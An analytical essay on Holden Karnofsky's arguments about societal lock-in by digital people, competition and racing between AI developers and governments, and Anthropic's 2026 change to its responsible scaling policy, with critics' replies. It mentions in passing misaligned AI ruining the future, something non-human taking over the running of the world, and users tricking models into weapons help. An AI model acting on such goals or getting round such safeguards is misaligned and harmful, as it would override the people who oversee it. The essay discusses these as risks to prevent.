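Even the most powerful rulers of the past eventually lost control. In his post on *lock-in*, Karnofsky asks whether advanced technology could change that. Lock-in is his term for key facts about a society, such as who rules it or which religion dominates, becoming fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. It is easiest to imagine in a society of digital people, because they are computer simulations.

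A lot changes when rulers die and others take power, but digital people need not age. New generations bring new values, but there might be none if nobody died and a territory was full. Governments today see and control only a little of what goes on, whereas whoever ran the computer that housed a virtual society could see everything in it and make copies of themselves to enforce the rules. Climate and shortages disrupt societies, but digital people would need few resources. Many governments want change because voters expect their lives to improve. Once there was little left to improve, more governments might prefer to keep things as they were.

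To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a regime would need a risk of failure below about one in 14 million per century. Karnofsky's answer is digital error correction, keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo any change. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others. The chance that most of them go wrong between the same two checks is about one in 330,000 with three copies and one in 100 million with five. This makes extreme stability against random damage plausible, but it offers much less protection against an enemy who tries to destroy all the copies at once.

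Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society can choose it at any point and may never be able to undo it. If the chance of choosing it were 1% per century, a society would have about a 37% chance of still being free of it after 100 centuries, and almost none after 1,000. Digital people might also live through many generations' worth of events in a single calendar century, because they could run much faster than we do. The weakness in this argument is that it assumes the 1% stays constant, when a society might get better at preventing lock-in. Karnofsky himself told the Dwarkesh Podcast that one might want to lock in a rule against any one person having all the power.

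### Competition between societies

Competition from outside is the one source of change that Karnofsky does not expect technology to remove. The economist Robin Hanson had pressed him on it in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (Overcoming Bias), a response to Karnofsky's 2021 posts. A totalitarian government has to pay for spies and restrict useful news and conversation so that rebels cannot organise. Societies that do neither can outcompete it. If repression cuts a society's growth from 3% a year to 2%, a rival that starts at the same size and keeps growing at 3% will be more than two and a half times as large after a century.

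Hanson thinks Karnofsky pictures digital people living in a kind of afterlife, cut off from the economy. Hanson instead expects them to do nearly all the work, including building and powering the computers they run on. He says resetting such a society to an earlier state would be "crazy expensive", because the restored workers would know how to use only the old equipment. In a comment below the post, someone who appears to be Karnofsky replies that a regime could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research. That would make a reset less expensive, though people would still have to relearn how to use what they had discovered.

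In his lock-in post, Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might still end. The first developer of AI able to automate science could gain a large enough lead to consolidate power on Earth, and there is no sign of anyone beyond Earth to challenge it. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy, perhaps with some means of enforcement. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

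The early-consolidation route assumes that a few months' lead could be worth centuries of progress, the claim that bottlenecks put most in doubt. The other two routes could work without that assumption. But an agreement would have to last as long as the societies it protected, and nobody knows whether attack or defence will be easier between the stars. Hanson grants that he would worry about a world government with no outside competitors, or about places where defence was much easier than attack. So the two of them agree on much of how lock-in could happen, and disagree mainly about whether those conditions are likely.

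### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky describes three possibilities. In *full discretionary lock-in*, a government, a coalition or a negotiated arrangement fixes whatever features of its society it likes. These could include protections for human rights, though he finds lock-in scary by default. In *predictable competitive dynamics*, societies control everything except the threat from one another. Nobody chooses the outcome, but we can guess its character, because the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings would fill most of the galaxy. They might do little except compete for resources. In *true dynamism*, the future stays open, perhaps because people took deliberate steps to prevent the other two.

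He argues that if this century determines which of these we get, there is a good case that it is the most important one, even if we get dynamism and great things happen later. I find this less convincing for dynamism than for the other two. By his own argument about time, an open society could still lock itself in later, so this century would determine the outcome only if the steps it took to stay open were very durable.

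When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how likely lock-in is if transformative AI arrives, Karnofsky said "a quarter, a third, a half, something like that", and added that he was making up numbers. *Stable totalitarianism* gives a highly simplified calculation that comes out below 1%. The two figures are not directly comparable, since totalitarian rule is only one of the things that a society might lock in, but the gap between them shows how little evidence anyone has.

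Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a serious enough possibility to raise the stakes of this century, but he is "far from confident in the thinking here". He believes most of the spirit of his series would hold without lock-in, because something very different from humans could still take over the running of the world this century, and we might get no later chance to influence how that happens. He therefore considers lock-in a less important weak point in his argument than the bottleneck objection.

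## What does he think should be done about who gets there first?

Karnofsky has warned since 2021 against putting too much emphasis on helping the right people lead on transformative AI, though this is a natural response if leading could make a country or coalition dominant. He has worked since 2025 for one of the companies competing to lead.

In a 2021 Cold Takes post on making the best of the most important century, Karnofsky describes two ways of choosing priorities. The *caution frame* focuses on how carefully people develop transformative AI, with haste as one of the main dangers. The *competition frame* focuses on who develops it first. The two often lead to opposite recommendations. Someone worried about competition might push for more AI investment at home and a hard line abroad, while someone worried about haste might discourage that investment and try to build trust between the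 major powers.

### Which transition would be best?

Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. Misaligned AI is the worst, and Adversarial Technological Maturity, in which rival coalitions with very advanced technology race or fight, is the second worst. *Negotiation and governance* is better. Countries might agree, for example, that each may create a certain number of digital people, with human rights protections, in a limited region of space. *Reflection* is the best outcome, in which the world puts off every irreversible step while people decide together what future they want. He takes this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, and admits that nobody knows how it would work or whether it could be fair.

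The ranking is a reason for caution, because rushing makes the two worst outcomes more likely. But who leads could still decide whether the world gets anything like reflection. Karnofsky says it could matter enormously which government is ahead, and that he doesn't feel great about any of them.

He nevertheless expects people to overrate competition. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an outcome that is bad for everybody, and people tend to be too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company or country is also lucrative and exciting. Falling behind a frightening rival is easy to picture, whereas misaligned AI reminds people of *The Terminator*. These are reasons to suspect a bias towards competition, but they don't establish how much weight competition deserves.

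What should be done depends a good deal on how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI ruins everything. Otherwise, a good government and a bad one are equally likely to lead, and the bad one's future is worth half as much as the good one's. Racing raises the good government's chance of leading from 50% to 60%. If racing also raises the risk of misaligned AI from 20% to 25%, that cancels the gain. If the bad government's future were worth nothing, racing would still be worthwhile until the risk reached 33%.

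The numbers are invented, and experts could not supply better ones. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. He gave serious weight to both frames and was unsure which mattered more. In the meantime, he recommended work that looked useful under either, such as alignment research and efforts to give governments better values and more thoughtful decision-makers.

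### Deals, delays and trust

By 2023 Karnofsky had some more specific ideas. In his overview on Cold Takes, he suggested that two equally matched rivals might agree in advance to share resources and territory, regardless of which one developed powerful AI first. He didn't know what such agreements would look like or whether anyone could enforce them.

The hard part of an agreement not to race is enforcing it. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of disaster for both sides. Two equal rivals would then each have a 40% chance of ending up with everything, so a guaranteed half is better for both. But if one pulls ahead and expects to win nine times in ten if disaster is avoided, breaking the agreement gives it a 72% chance of everything. The agreement has to hold when one side has the most to gain by leaving it, and accelerating growth could bring that moment on quickly.

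The United States and China are now discussing AI, but they are far from a deal of this kind. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) reports a US claim that the leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

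Karnofsky's overview also raises the possibility of slowing everyone down. Each company or government has a reason to hurry, but agreements or regulation covering all of them could remove some of the pressure. Slowing down would address the risk that society might adapt badly to very fast change, as well as the risk of one side dominating.

He was confident that good decision-makers should make the key decisions, but much less confident that anyone could identify them. He had watched two companies each say it was helping the world by trying to beat the other. He suggested trusting developers more if they are willing to hurt their own chances of leading to reduce everyone's risk from misaligned AI. He compared this to the judgment of Solomon, in which two women claim the same baby and the king recognises the true mother because she would rather give it up than see it cut in half.

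He thought it arguably clear that non-authoritarian countries would make better leaders in AI than authoritarian ones. But urging American policymakers to win the race made him "quite nervous". He expected them to care about competition to the exclusion of caution, and feared a nationalised project that raced ahead recklessly and provoked other governments into starting their own. The United States could also have better odds of winning if most AI research stayed in private companies, because other governments might find it easier to mobilise huge sums quickly.

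### A careful company at the front

By 2023, Karnofsky was open to backing an AI company. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he described a four-part playbook: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful and careful AI lab. He also argued that year that cautious developers with a small lead might turn it into a large one by using AI of roughly human ability to work on safety. He fears power imbalances because leads can compound in this way, but he would trust a cautious developer more than others with such a lead.

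He also sat on OpenAI's board for four years while running Open Philanthropy. He later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, and he has a financial stake in the company through her. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he was "not exactly a neutral party". He said that non-profits can offer neutrality but he can't, because people would rightly doubt his independence wherever he worked.

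Karnofsky argues in favor of Anthropic on the grounds that only a company with leading models can reduce risk in some ways. Such a company can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. If being responsible helps it recruit, competitors may have to become more responsible too. It can also tell the world how powerful AI behaves in practice.

Karnofsky draws a comparison with farm animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and made faster progress than they could have through legislation. The approach worked because the pledges cost the companies little and still helped the animals somewhat. Karnofsky doesn't think such measures are enough for AI. He told 80,000 Hours that getting risk really low would require government rules that bind every developer.

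### Do the other developers want to slow down?

Many people in AI safety regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer would prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. On this view, a worried person who joins an AI company makes the problem worse, like someone who litters because everyone else does.

Karnofsky accepts the moral point about litter but thinks AI is different. He argues that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If Anthropic withdrew, those developers would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears left the field. He would like slower progress, but thinks their leaving would do more harm than good because they would lose their influence.

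Part of this argument doesn't distinguish his view from the one he rejects, because in a prisoner's dilemma each player is also delighted when the other gives up alone. The two views differ on whether rivals would accept a slowdown that bound everyone. Karnofsky thinks he is well placed to know because he has heard what many of the main players tell different people in different settings, but outsiders can't check those conversations. He said he would have "egg on my face" if most developers secretly wanted to slow down, and that he would be surprised to learn that, for example, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or people working on AI in China felt that way.

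In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk agreed within hours. Trent is suspicious of the proposal because slowing progress would also protect the companies already in the lead. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that the companies kept releasing more capable models, and concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risk.

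The new releases fit Karnofsky's view, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone keeps racing until there is a binding agreement. The public statements are some evidence against him, at least about Musk. A better test would be whether these companies accepted rules that put them at a disadvantage. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common assumption that coordination is infeasible, noting that four of the people supposedly forced to race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. But an agreement among those four would still have to deal with whoever was just behind them.

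In "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew the opposite conclusion about where worried people should work. Karnofsky's 2025 remarks predate that piece, but they imply that such an exodus would do more harm than good. Karnofsky's estimate of a slight slowdown is slightly at odds with his argument that talented researchers matter a great deal. But several leading companies are close together, so losing one company's staff might set the frontier back only by months.

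### Dropping the promise to pause

A *responsible scaling policy* is a developer's published account of the safeguards it should have before it trains or releases AI with particular dangerous abilities. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. That year, in a post about pausing AI development, he argued that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree to pause under certain conditions, and that this broader consensus could lead to regulation.

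Anthropic's policy became the main focus of his job there. Earlier versions led many readers to think the company would pause, alone if necessary, whenever its safeguards fell short. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It sets out the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should have, and separately requires the company to publish risk reports and a roadmap for its own safety work.

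Karnofsky had pushed for the change for a year. He thinks these policies work when they set targets that are ambitious but achievable. The old policy led many departments to cooperate on stopping users from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But the next set of safeguards would have had to withstand attacks by state-backed programmes, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing them within two years. He saw no plausible way to build them in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. The company would also have faced constant pressure to argue that its models were not yet dangerous enough to trigger the rule.

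He also doubts there will be a clear moment to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, after much research, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. He thinks a company that paused alone on such evidence would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race is often the most credible person to offer a draw. Pausing alone might still be right in some circumstances, but he does not think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to justify promising to do it.

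The broken commitment troubled critics more than the reasoning did. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. If the promise had always depended on what competitors did, the policy could have said so. Karnofsky replies that voluntary pauses were never a core goal of his, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead. He does wish that Anthropic's first policy had sounded less like a unilateral promise. He explains his own intentions fairly well, but that doesn't help people who relied on what the company's staff told them.

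Another objection is to Karnofsky's claim that governments have not come close to requiring companies to pause under certain circumstances. A critic pointed to the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Because the companies make that judgment themselves, this is weaker than having an outside regulator decide, but it does make a company's own safety policy matter more.

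The new policy depends a lot on Anthropic's goodwill. Karnofsky concedes that it does not force the reports or the roadmap to be any good. It would also let Anthropic go ahead with a high-risk system, as long as the company explained its reasoning, compared its safeguards with its competitors', and described what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Has he changed his mind?

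Karnofsky's later position doesn't flatly contradict his earlier one. In 2021 he acknowledged that someone in the caution frame might favour moving quickly, so that one country could gain a clear enough lead to take its time over safety. If rivals won't slow down whatever a careful company does, that company has a stronger case for joining them.

But that argument for haste depends on a clear lead. In a November critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is in practice racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. In CA23's account, Anthropic would then pause to use its lead for alignment research, and finally gamble on a *pivotal act*, a drastic step meant to end the danger for good. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Even if AI made safety research ten times faster, that would allow less than ten months' worth of work at the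 old pace. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That influence is closer to the case Karnofsky made in 2025, which requires Anthropic to have leading models but not to be far ahead.

His warning about good guys is harder to reconcile with what he says now. In 2021 he feared that people would be too confident in the leaders they favoured, and in 2023 he mentioned the temptation to overrate people like oneself. In 2025 he said that Anthropic, his wife's company, ultimately cared most about safety. He may be right, but this is the kind of judgment he had warned about.

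Version 3 also does badly on his own test of trustworthiness, because Anthropic withdrew a promise to sacrifice its position for safety. One critic of the policy argued that caution depends on what a developer does, so a company that matches its reckless rivals is no longer cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, does credit the company with sometimes doing things he greatly appreciates, even at substantial sacrifice, but he says it can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The comparison with Solomon is also weak here, because the king could return the baby to the woman who gave it up, while nobody is in a position to hand the lead in AI to a company that steps aside.

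A company that races because of this has a strong reason to try to change the situation. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) leaves open whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. He argues that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic's leaders are not doing this. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people that the situation is terrifying, and that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause. Anthropic's own efforts are more mixed. It drafted a federal AI bill, leaked in 2026, that Mowshowitz judged not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law.
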